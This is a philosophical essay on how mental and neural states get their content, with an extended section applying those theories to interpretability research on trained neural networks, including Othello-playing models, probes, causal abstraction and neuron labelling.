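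Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that neuroscientists have to assign content before they can identify vehicles, because they look for neural signals that vary with what they take to be the content, such as a feature of a stimulus. In *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that neuroscientists have to look for such a variable. But one can test whether a cell's firing varies with the direction of a rat's head without assuming that the cell represents that direction. A reader objected that even the phrase "prey-catching mechanism" is an interpretation. Egan replied, in the comments on *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, that describing the thing to be explained in intentional terms does not make the explanation intentional.

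Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, is more sceptical, holding that discussion of neural computation also relies on idealised models. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, thinks Egan already concedes too much to the theorist. If we cannot say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it does not follow that they represent nothing or that their content depends on our interests. Egan agrees that the causal facts limit the choice of content. For example, a system's states could not represent share prices unless they tracked them. The dispute is about the remaining choices. Some may depend on the theorist, but Shea's account of how a rat exploits relations among its place cells suggests that facts about the animal can settle more of them than Egan allows.

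Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* explains how talk of representation can help scientists who have no definition of it. Someone who finds a computer on a beach can think of its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and of its circuits as logical operations. She can then use the structure of logic to model what causes what inside the machine. Astronomy serves the same purpose for the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated the movements of the sun and moon. Richmond's explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the scientists can already think about logic and the moon.

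### The theorist's own thoughts

Egan's account seems to apply to the theorist's own thoughts as well. When a theorist thinks that a state represents an edge, her thought also has its content only relative to a gloss. Someone has to supply that gloss in another thought that has content, so the interpreter regress begins again.

In her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan extends the account to beliefs by comparing belief attribution to measurement. As Orlandi explains, when we say that an object is at 20°C, we use a number to pick out a physical property that is not itself a number. Similarly, when we say that someone believes it is raining, we pick out a complex of causes in her without implying that she is related to an inner state that means "It is raining". If this is right, some complex of causes makes the theorist write "edge" in her notebook whether or not anyone describes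 it as a belief, so she can work without waiting for an endless series of glosses. But if we ask what makes it true that she meant edges and not jumps in light, the answer is another gloss, about which we can ask the same question.

Egan therefore accepts that all content depends on interpretation. She can fairly say that this is not a circular definition, because she isn't offering a general theory of what representation is. But she gives up the claim that there is a final fact about what anyone means.

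Orlandi doubts the comparison with temperature because choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit is arbitrary in a way that choosing "believes it is raining" is not. A realist will also ask why those words pick out the state that makes people take umbrellas. The *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* adds that 212°F and 100°C are the same temperature, whereas water and XYZ are different substances, so thoughts about them are not one thing measured on two scales.

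Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, accepts much of what Egan says about science but not what she infers about ordinary thought. If scientists consider only causal relations from the outset, their failure to find intentional relations is not evidence that there are none. Egan responds in *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta* that we do not have to choose between science and common sense. She says we use commonsense psychology both to find the causes of behaviour and to judge whether behaviour is rational.

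Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, suspects that views like Egan's threaten to collapse into dualism, eliminativism or naturalism. The theorist's own thoughts show why. If causal facts alone determine what she means, naturalism is right. If nothing does, she doesn't really mean anything. Otherwise, her thoughts have content that we cannot reduce to anything else.

### Content as a scientific kind

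Tyler Burge accepts unreduced content but does not think this makes it mysterious. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argues that representation is a basic kind in the science of perception and that a kind that explains so much does not need a reduction. He distinguishes perception from mere "sensory registration", in which a state varies with a stimulus and has the function of doing so. Constancy is a typical sign of perception. For example, someone 1.8 metres tall takes up about 20 degrees of our field of view from 5 metres away and about 10 degrees from 10 metres away, but seems about the same height. When psychologists explain how the visual system achieves this, they classify its states by the conditions under which those states would be accurate.

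Burge also argues that teleosemantics confuses accuracy with usefulness. A rabbit that flees from a harmless shadow may live longer for its caution, but its perception is still wrong. Teleosemanticists can reply that their standard of error depends on past successes, not on whether a particular response is useful.

Michael Rescorla makes a claim similar to Burge's about Bayesian models of perception. According to Egan, he argues that the generalisations in these models identify perceptual states as estimates of particular shapes in the world, so content is part of the science rather than a gloss on it. She answers that the models do not yet specify the internal structures and processes, so we can't tell whether content will be essential to the finished theory. Her answer is a fair reason to withhold judgement, but it doesn't give us reason to expect that the finished theory will do without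 content.

An undefined term can't make a definition circular. Physicists explain what electric charge does without defining it in terms of something else, and economists use "inflation" without reducing it to physics. So it seems too harsh to treat irreducible content as a kind of dualism, as Egan does when setting out the options that Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin identify. Burge also holds that a creature's causal relations to its environment help determine what its perceptions are about, but he does not claim that we can state sufficient conditions without mentioning representation.

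Defining representation by constancy again risks circularity. We can describe constancy physically, as a state's tendency to vary with height while distance changes. But a simple device that multiplied an angle by a distance would also have such a state. If we exclude the device because it does not perceive, we rely on the notion of perception, which constancy was supposed to explain. Burge avoids the circle only by not stating the base clause, so he does not answer Boghossian's question of how a physical arrangement could guarantee a thought.

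### Content from consciousness

Other philosophers think conscious experience supplies the base clause. On this view, called phenomenal intentionality, what an experience is like for the person who has it is enough to give it content. Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended the view in 2002. They argued that when someone seems to see a red ball on a table, the character of her experience already determines how the world would have to be for the experience to be accurate. Causal links can then settle which ball the experience is about.

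This would explain how Swampman could have thoughts without a history, as long as he has conscious experiences. The theory also needs no interpreter, because having an experience feels like something to a person whether or not anyone else attributes it to her.

But it is hard to describe the character of an experience in non-intentional terms. If we say that it seems to someone that there is a red ball, we have already included the content. If we describe only a feeling or quality, like the dull ache of a tooth, it is unclear why the experience should be about anything outside the person having it. Defenders can reply that the character and the content are the same thing, and we should not expect to derive one from the other. That may be true, but it identifies content with another property that nobody has reduced, so we would still have to explain consciousness.

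The theory also has trouble with unconscious states, such as those in early vision or the beliefs of someone asleep. Uriah Kriegel suggested in 2011 that these have derived content, fixed by how an ideal interpreter would interpret them. The interpreter's own content would come from her conscious experience, so the regress would stop with her. But this makes the content of a rat's unconscious navigational states depend on how a hypothetical conscious being would interpret them. A theorist who rejects this could deny that unconscious states have content, but would then have to abandon many current psychological explanations.

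### Minds without content

Hutto and Myin reject such explanations of the simplest minds. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they argue that covariation is not content. A tree's rings vary with its age, but they do not represent its age in a way that could be true or false. They think covariation is still not enough for content when natural selection is added, and they call this difficulty "the hard problem of content".

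They think animals are more than mere machines. In later work, they say that an animal can be directed at things in its surroundings, as a frog is directed at a fly, without representing them as being any particular way. Full content arises later, when people take part in social practices, such as language, that have shared standards for what counts as a correct claim.

Egan's work may give Hutto and Myin some support. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if deflationists are right, we have reason to think that some forms of cognition lack content. If the computation and the environment fully explain why the frog snaps, content adds nothing to the explanation. But Egan treats content as a gloss in people as well as frogs, whereas Hutto and Myin think that people who share a language have thoughts that really are true or false.

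This view avoids the circle for basic minds because there is no content to define. The difficulty arises instead with the first social practices. Suppose early humans begin to avoid anyone who gives the snake call when there is no snake. If they do so because they judge the call false, they already have thoughts with content. If their avoidance is only a reaction that past experience has strengthened, the explanation is not circular. But the process then looks like a signalling game, and it is hard to see why it should create content between people but not between monkeys, or between two mechanisms in a frog.

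Hutto and Myin could answer that people in shared practices not only reinforce single calls but also correct one another's inferences. These corrections could let their words distinguish "fly" from "small dark thing", which the frog's state seems unable to do. But Hutto and Myin would have to explain, without mentioning content, how such corrections began and why they set a standard that the whole group could fail to meet.

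It also has to explain what animals without language do. A frog snapping at something in front of it may only need to respond directly to its surroundings. A rat whose place cells run through a route before it moves is harder to explain this way, because the food at the end of the route may be out of sight. If the sequence guides the rat's choice, and a mismatch between the cells and the maze sends it the wrong way, it is natural to say that the rat was wrong about where the path led.

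## What the internal states of trained networks are about

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial neural network and set any unit's activity to whatever they like, which neuroscientists cannot do with the cells in a rat's brain. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore treat such networks as a test bed for ideas about computation and representation. If we have every physical fact about a network and still can't tell what its states are about, better instruments will not solve the problem.

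A network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with 0. The list that a layer passes on is called its activation vector. Training gradually changes the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that comes next.

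### Two uses of "representation"

Engineers often call any activation vector between input and output a representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe this as the least demanding of several uses of the word. In this sense, any function of some data represents those data, unless it gives the same result for all of them. This lets engineers compare vectors without first defining representation. But Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes William Ramsey's complaint that this usage turns the representational theory of mind into a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

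The loose use does not settle what a state represents. A vector computed from a sentence carries information about the sentence's length, language and subject, and about whatever else correlates with these. Baker and colleagues add that this use provides no standard of error. Suppose someone wears prisms that flip the image entering her eyes, and at first she reaches left for things on her right. Her visual states carry as much information about where things are as those of someone without prisms, so information alone does not explain why hers are the ones in error.

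The word "feature" causes similar trouble. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers use it both for a part of the network, such as a direction in the space of activation vectors, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. The first is a vehicle and the second is a content. Someone who has found a feature in the first sense still has to show what content it has, if any.

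### A network that never saw a board

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Four of the 64 squares are full at the start, so a game has at most 60 moves.

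The network had the same design as a language model, but its tokens were the names of the 60 squares. The researchers trained it to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without giving it the rules, the layout of the board or the colours of the discs. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal about 0.01 per cent of the time. It hadn't simply memorised the games, because a network trained without games that began with one particular opening move still almost always predicted legal moves in those games.

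Keeping track of which discs are where helps in predicting legal moves, so the researchers used a probe to look for states that did this.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from another model's activations. For Othello, the researchers recorded the network's activation vector after each move in many games. They also replayed each game with a program that followed the rules and labeled every square as black, white or empty. They then trained the probe to predict these labels from the vectors.

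The simplest probe is linear. It gives each label a score by multiplying the numbers in the vector by the probe's own weights and adding up the results, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W h), \qquad \text{softmax}(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If the scores for black, white and empty are 2, −2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.72, 0.01 and 0.27. If the square is black, the loss is −log₂ 0.72, or 0.47 bits. Training changes *W* to reduce the average loss, and the researchers then test the probe on positions it was not trained on.

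A low loss shows that the activations carry information about the label. If *Z* is the label and *h* the vector, then

$$I(Z;h) \;\geq\; H(Z) - \text{average loss}$$

where *H(Z)* is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the vector. With three equally common labels, this uncertainty is 1.58 bits, so an average loss of 0.10 bits means that the vectors carry at least 1.48 bits about the square.

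Li and colleagues found that linear probes misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares. Probes with one extra layer, which can learn nonlinear rules, had an error rate of 1.7 per cent at best. For an untrained network with random weights, the best rate was 26.2 per cent. This comparison shows how much a probe can achieve by learning about Othello itself, without help from what the network has learned.

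Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. Linear probes then classified more than 99 per cent of squares correctly. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. No linear rule can combine two facts in this way, so the earlier linear probes failed even though the information was in a simple form.

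Researchers supply the labels for a probe, so they use their own concepts to find out what a network's internal state is about. This is no more circular than using sentences to describe granite. An account of original content would be circular if it claimed that those concepts also give the state its content, because it would then explain the network's content by the researchers' content.

The change of labels counts against the second claim. Nanda and colleagues studied the same kind of network as Li and colleagues and found that one set of labels fitted its activations much better than the other. If labelling created the content, neither set could have fitted better. But labels limit what a probe can find, since nobody can train a probe for a property nobody has thought of, and a good fit shows only that the information is present in the activations.

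### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, and a test for each. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Harding treats these criteria as components that different theories of content can share, rather than as a complete definition.

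The test for information is a probe that succeeds on new inputs.

We can test whether a system uses information by removing it and seeing whether the system does worse. We don't know in advance how the later layers read the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The probes should be of a kind that the later layers could plausibly resemble, which may mean that they are linear and no larger than necessary. An "ablate" intervention changes an activation vector so that all successful probes of this kind give less certain predictions about the property, while probes for other properties give nearly the same results. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the system uses the information. Suppose a model has to continue "The man with the children", and we remove the information about whether the subject is singular. If the model previously gave "is" a high probability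 and now divides that probability between "is" and "are", that is evidence of use. If it switches to "was", the intervention has probably disturbed something else.

The test for error works in the other direction. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect that its vector for "waltzes" represents the word as a verb. A "correct" intervention changes the vector so that the probes classify the word as a noun, again without affecting other properties. If the model then gives a higher probability to "grammatical", the original vector had misrepresented the word.

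In the Othello network, Li and colleagues went further than removing information and altered the activations until the probe classified one chosen disc as the other colour. They then let the remaining layers run and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on a board with that one disc changed. If there were eight such moves, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. In half of the 1,000 test cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 with unaltered activations to 0.12 with altered ones. In the other half, which used positions that no legal series of moves could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

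This is good evidence that the network uses these states. It does not quite test for error, because the researchers mostly began with accurate states and made them inaccurate. To test for error, researchers would start from a position where the network predicts an illegal move, find a square that the probes misclassify, and check whether correcting the network's state for that square fixes the prediction.

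Most of the terms in these tests are physical or statistical. "Expected" is an exception, since what we expect depends on what we think the state is about. That is acceptable in a test because the prediction can fail. "Worse" also assumes a standard, which comes from a task that Harding stipulates. The criteria therefore establish what a state represents relative to a task, but not whether the network has that task independently of the people who study it.

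Yetman thinks it is a mistake to tie representation to success. Someone who consistently holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but she is still using a map. Yetman therefore requires only that the information a state carries enable robust behaviour related to what it represents. This avoids the need for a standard of success, but a state's content then has to come from the information it carries. Since a state carries information about many things, we need some other way to choose which of them it represents.

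### The board, the moves so far or the next move

Suppose the Othello network is in a particular state when the square D4 holds a disc belonging to the player about to move. The state could be about the square, the moves made so far, or the moves that are legal next. The accounts of content from earlier sections favour different answers.

| Account | What the state is about | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
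| Causal | The moves so far | Thousands of different lists produce the state, and have little in common except their effect on D4 |
| Functional | A pattern in the moves, the square or the legal next moves, depending on the version | Training history does not clearly favour one version |
| Structural | A place in something laid out like an Othello board | Anything else with the same layout and rules fits equally well |
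| Latent structure | The square, insofar as it affects later moves | Some facts about the board drop out |

A causal account gives little support to the view that the network's states represent the board, because the board affects the network only through the list of moves. Fodor's test of dependence gives the same result. If the rules changed so that trapped discs kept their colour, the same list of moves would still put the network into the same state, though D4 might now hold a disc of a different colour. If the moves stopped affecting the network, the board could not affect it either. So the link with the board depends on the link with the moves.

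Functional accounts disagree here, as they did about the frog. The state is about a pattern in the moves if we go by what it responds to, but about the disc on D4, or perhaps just the legal moves, if we go by what later layers need in order to predict well. Even if there was no physical board, the state had something to be about during training, because the program that generated the games had to keep a record of all the squares to work out which moves were legal.

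On a structural account, representation depends on whether the network relies on relations among its states. Whether a move is legal depends on the discs in a line, so the later layers presumably combine the states for the squares in that line. If they do, the relations the network relies on correspond to the geometry of the board. Newman's objection does not make this correspondence trivial, because the relations are causally real, but they would match a purely abstract game with the same rules equally well.

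For games of random legal moves, the board and the player to move contain everything in the past that helps to predict the future, so together they are almost the same as a causal state in Crutchfield's sense. They differ slightly because, late in a game, the colour of some discs can no longer affect any move. Two boards that differ only in those discs belong to the same causal state, so a network that tracked only causal states would not distinguish them.

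The interventions help narrow the choice. Li and colleagues set the activations to match a position that no legal game can reach, and the later layers still produced the moves that would be legal on that board. This is hard to explain if the states are about lists of moves, because there was no possible list for the altered states to be about. It also seems strained to say that each state is about the next legal moves, since the moves that a disc on D4 helps make legal depend on the discs around it.

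Still, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) gives some support to the last suggestion. They trained networks on Othello moves, then trained them further on a small amount of data to output the whole board. The boards were often partly wrong, but many of the wrong boards allowed exactly the same next moves as the right ones. The networks seemed to have learned to group positions by their legal moves, and to apply these groupings to new tasks more readily than the positions themselves.

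These results are compatible. A probe with plenty of training data can find information about every square, while Vafa and colleagues tested how a network uses its states when it has little data to learn from. Together, the results suggest that "D4 is mine" is a good description of what the later layers use in ordinary play, but that the network may distinguish boards that call for the same moves less sharply than a human player does.

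### Beliefs about a hidden state

In Othello, the moves played so far determine the state of the board. In other settings, even a perfect predictor remains uncertain about the state of the process that generates its input, and can at best assign a probability to each possible state. Researchers call this list of probabilities a belief state, though the term does not imply that anyone believes anything.

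In the lamp example, flashes always come in pairs. After a dark second or a completed pair, there is an even chance that a new pair begins. Someone who starts watching at a random moment does not know whether the lamp is halfway through a pair. Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities.

| Seen so far | Probability that a pair is half complete | Probability of a flash next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 2/3 |
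| Flash | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Flash, flash | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Dark | 0 | 1/2 |
| Dark, flash | 1 | 1 |

Adam Shai, Sarah Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated sequences from small processes of this kind and trained transformers to predict the next token. One process had three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The points that an ideal observer would pass through form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the network's activations to these points, and its output reproduced the fractal. The pattern was absent before training and emerged gradually during it.

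In the lamp example, the probability of a flash determines the belief state, so we couldn't tell a state that tracks the lamp from one that only encodes the next prediction. Shai and colleagues also used a process in which different belief states sometimes give the same probabilities for the next token and differ only in the probabilities they give for later ones. The network kept these belief states apart, with the information spread over several layers, so its states carry information about more than the next token.

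The labels in this experiment are the hidden states of the process that the researchers wrote, which raises the question of whether the network tracks those states in particular. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), Paul Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Shai studied processes that have no finite description in terms of ordinary hidden states and probabilities, but have compact ones that use the mathematics of quantum theory or a generalisation of it. They trained networks on these processes, using ordinary computers, and found that the activations were arranged as the compact descriptions predict. So the structure inside a network need not match the hidden variables that a person would naturally choose. Researchers can discover this mismatch by experiment, which would make little sense if their own description determined the structure.

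The belief-state experiments mainly show that the information is present in an easily readable form. They provide less evidence about whether the later layers use it, and none about what the hidden states stand for, because training on the same sequence would produce the same network whether the sequence recorded a lamp, a coin or a list of numbers.

### Almost any algorithm in almost any network

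Most of these studies rely on linear maps. We can see why by asking when a network carries out a particular algorithm, which depends on how its states work together. For example, psychologists give children and animals a task in which they must judge whether the relation between two objects, same or different, matches the relation between two others. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results.

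According to Geiger and colleagues, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a "causal abstraction" of it. This requires a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's, and a map ω from changes we could make to the network to changes we could make to the algorithm, such that

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm and *i* is any of the changes in question. If we change the network, run it and translate the result, we should get what the algorithm produces after the corresponding change.

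In one of their examples, each pair of inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, feeds into two units with the values max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). If the pair is (1, 0), the units have the values 1 and 0. If it is (1, 1), both are 0. The map therefore matches "same" to the two units having equal values. Suppose the first pair is (1, 0) and the second is (1, 1). The inputs differ in the first pair but not in the second, so the answer is "no". If we give the first pair's units the values they would have had for (1, 1), the answer should change to "yes", and it does.

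In networks trained on the task, no set of individual units played this role, but researchers found the algorithm after rotating the activation vectors. Rotation is a reversible linear map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if we allow any reversible map, however complicated, then under fairly weak conditions any network counts as implementing any algorithm for its task. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. A map can then assign to each activation vector the values the algorithm would have at that point, and a change in those values can correspond to a vector from which the later layers produce the required output.

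In one experiment, the task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". With flexible enough maps, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. Changing the activations had the effect the algorithm predicted 100 per cent of the time. On the task with two pairs, the figure was over 80 per cent for untrained networks.

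This is Newman's objection in a new setting, since an experimenter with enough freedom in choosing the map can find any structure in nearly anything. So passing an intervention test is not enough for content if the experimenter may choose any map. The objection also makes the first Othello result look weaker than the second, because Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes, while linear ones were enough for Nanda and colleagues.

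Limiting the maps would avoid the trivial result, but the limit needs a justification. If we choose linear maps because people find them easier to understand, then which algorithm a network implements depends partly on us. A better reason is that each layer starts by computing weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can directly use information that is available in linear form. Baker and colleagues call this a usable format. Signals leaving the retina, by contrast, contain information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them extensively before that information is easy to read. The later layers determine which formats are usable, and we can work this out from their weights without knowing what any state means. Borderline cases may remain, because some networks seem to rely on information in nonlinear form. Sutter and colleagues also found that the maps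 needed for a perfect match became simpler as the language models were trained, which suggests that training makes a real difference that unrestricted maps conceal.

Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive notion of implementation but deny that every implementation gives a good explanation. Suppose a child succeeds at the task with shapes and faces. If she really compares the objects in each pair, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, once she can tell them apart. If she fails, her state did not represent sameness in general. A contrived map gives no reason to expect success with arrows. The test is useful because its result does not depend on the theorist. But Geiger and colleagues also hold that a good explanation suits the interests of the people who want it, and if content depended on those interests, it would depend on interpreters again.

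Error poses a further problem. Suppose a network follows an algorithm on every input but one, where it treats two different objects as the same. It misrepresents them according to that algorithm, but not according to a slightly more complicated one that has an exception for that input and describes the network perfectly. This is the disjunction problem again, with algorithms in place of causes. To count the output as a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. If the network or its training tended to correct that output, that would be a reason to count it as a mistake, independent of our preferences.

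### Labels written by another network

Large language models have too many internal states for people to label by hand, so researchers use other models to label them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues gave GPT-4 passages of text and a record of how strongly one neuron in a smaller model, GPT-2, responded to each token. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to, then used only that description to predict the neuron's responses to further text. The researchers scored each description by how well the predictions matched the real responses. They did this for all of GPT-2's roughly 300,000 neurons. Most descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

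These scores would be hard to understand if the descriptions gave the neurons their content. A description can be wrong, and another labeller can produce a better one for the same neuron. The procedure uses one network's states to detect a pattern already present in another's. Anyone who claimed that a neuron is about horses because GPT-4 describes it that way would have to explain what makes GPT-4's word "horses" mean horses. Appealing to a third network would start the interpreter regress, and appealing to English speakers would make the neuron's content derived.

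The description also covers only what activates the neuron, so it leaves the disjunction problem unsolved. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out that a method based on correlation cannot determine whether a vector is about horses but sometimes responds to cows by mistake, or works correctly and has two unrelated meanings.

Researchers also make choices before they label anything. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activation vectors as combinations of a few elements from a large stock, and then label the elements. The researcher's choices affect how many elements there are and how finely they divide things up, which Williams and colleagues discuss as "feature splitting". One analysis may have a single element for horses where another has several for different kinds of horse. Williams and colleagues question whether there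 must be one true division, since biologists usefully study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. Accepting several divisions need not make content depend on the researcher, because the network determines what each element responds to and affects, even if her interests determine which division she studies.

A model can also put some of its own states into words, and Gurnee and colleagues published work on these verbalizable representations in July 2026. We could call a state verbalizable if it can lead the model to produce a suitable report. A definition of content that used this idea would be circular if "suitable" meant "true to the state's content." We could avoid the circularity by saying that the state raises the probability of certain words, which is a physical fact about the model. But the words get their meanings from the people who use them, so a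 state that got its content from the words would have derived content. Neither problem arises if researchers use verbal reports to detect content rather than define it. The reports then only have to be reliable, which researchers can check by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes with it.

### Does training supply functions?

Landau and Keren, following Shea, hold that learning can give rise to functions. If so, training may supply the functions that teleosemantics needs. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* concludes that, to find out what a state is about, researchers would have to study how training shaped it as well as what it does now.

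One objection is that training doesn't select. Natural selection keeps some organisms and eliminates others, whereas the usual training method adjusts each weight slightly in the direction calculated to reduce the loss. This difference seems unimportant, because the effect on the loss still explains why the weights are as they are. A stronger objection is that some states may be by-products, like the sound of a heartbeat. A probe may find a pattern that never helped to reduce the loss. Researchers can investigate this by saving copies of the network during training and removing the pattern from each one. If the loss never rises, the pattern probably had no function.

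Any functions that a trained network's states have would not be borrowed from engineers in the way a trackpad's function is. The designer of a trackpad intends that very part to move the cursor. Engineers have reasons for choosing a network's loss, but nobody intended the Othello network to have a state for D4. Similarly, a farmer who breeds sheep for their wool decides which sheep leave offspring, without intending any of the genes that spread as a result. The farmer's goal explains why there was selection for wool, but those particular genes spread because of their effects.

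Training histories also make the theory harder to apply. Harding points out that current language models are trained in several stages with different losses, and that they can learn a new task from examples in their input without any change to their weights. It is unclear whether a task learned this way gives their states a function. A state may therefore have different functions from different stages, or be useful now for something training never shaped it to do.

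### Text or the world

If training does give a language model's states functions, we still have to work out what those functions concern. A state that marks "waltzes" as a noun, for example, is about a word, whichever theory we accept. The dispute is over states that seem to concern things like horses and cities.

The argument that internal states are about text starts from the training loss, which depends only on how well the model predicts the next token. Suppose that most of the texts a model is trained on repeat a false story about Einstein's schooldays. A model that continues the story in the usual way predicts well, so it has made no mistake by the standard of its training. We may call the output false, but in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, one author compares this with an error in Wikipedia, which misrepresents only through its readers. In *What do Large Language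 Models Represent?*, Ruyant reaches a similar view from the philosophy of scientific models. He argues that a language model does not directly represent the world, but a class of appropriate linguistic productions that its makers construct. He is discussing the whole model, used as a scientist uses a model, so his claim is about derived content and leaves open whether internal states have content of their own.

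The argument that a model's states represent the world, rather than just text, is that the text itself depends on the world. What people write about journeys, for example, depends on where cities are. Suppose the relations between some of a model's states match the distances between cities, and changing the state for Lyon changes the travel times the model gives for journeys there. The real distances then help explain why the model's predictions succeed across many kinds of text. The text is only an intermediary between the cities and the model, as light is between the fly and the frog.

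But the comparison with the frog is imperfect. Frogs would starve if light kept producing the same patterns when there were no flies, whereas the model would predict just as well if writers kept producing the same sentences about a city that had never existed. The model's success therefore seems to depend on what writers say, whether or not it is true, while the frog's depends on the flies themselves. The Othello network is a more favourable case. Every move in its training games was legal given the program's record of the board, so nothing in its training could separate success at predicting moves from accuracy about the board.

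A commenter on the dialogue suggests explaining error by predictions instead of functions. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse in the dark will expect to see a horse when she switches on a torch, and will be wrong. This works well for an observer who can look at the animal. But a model that receives only text can make wrong predictions only about further text, so the suggestion does not by itself show that the model's states are about anything other than text.

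Harding reports several ways of adding what is missing. Some philosophers hold that a state's role within the network fixes part of its content, and they add a causal theory to connect the state with the world. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think a model's words can refer to things because the model belongs to a community of speakers, so the content of its words would depend on the content of theirs. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that later stages of training can give a model tasks that involve the world. If people reward a model for true answers, a state that tracks the facts will survive training better than one that tracks what people commonly write.

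This last proposal is promising, but rewards from people depend on what those people believe. If all the raters believe the story about Einstein, they will reward the model for repeating it. Their role is like that of the teacher in Dretske's learning period. Some rewards do not depend on anyone's beliefs in this way. A model can be trained to write programs and rewarded only when they produce a certain output when run. A state that tracks a file's contents then helps to earn the reward because the file really has those contents. The engineers chose the test, but their beliefs about the file do not affect whether the program passes. On a functional account, this is a reason to think the state is about the file, though the same training does nothing to connect the model's other states with Einstein or Lyon.
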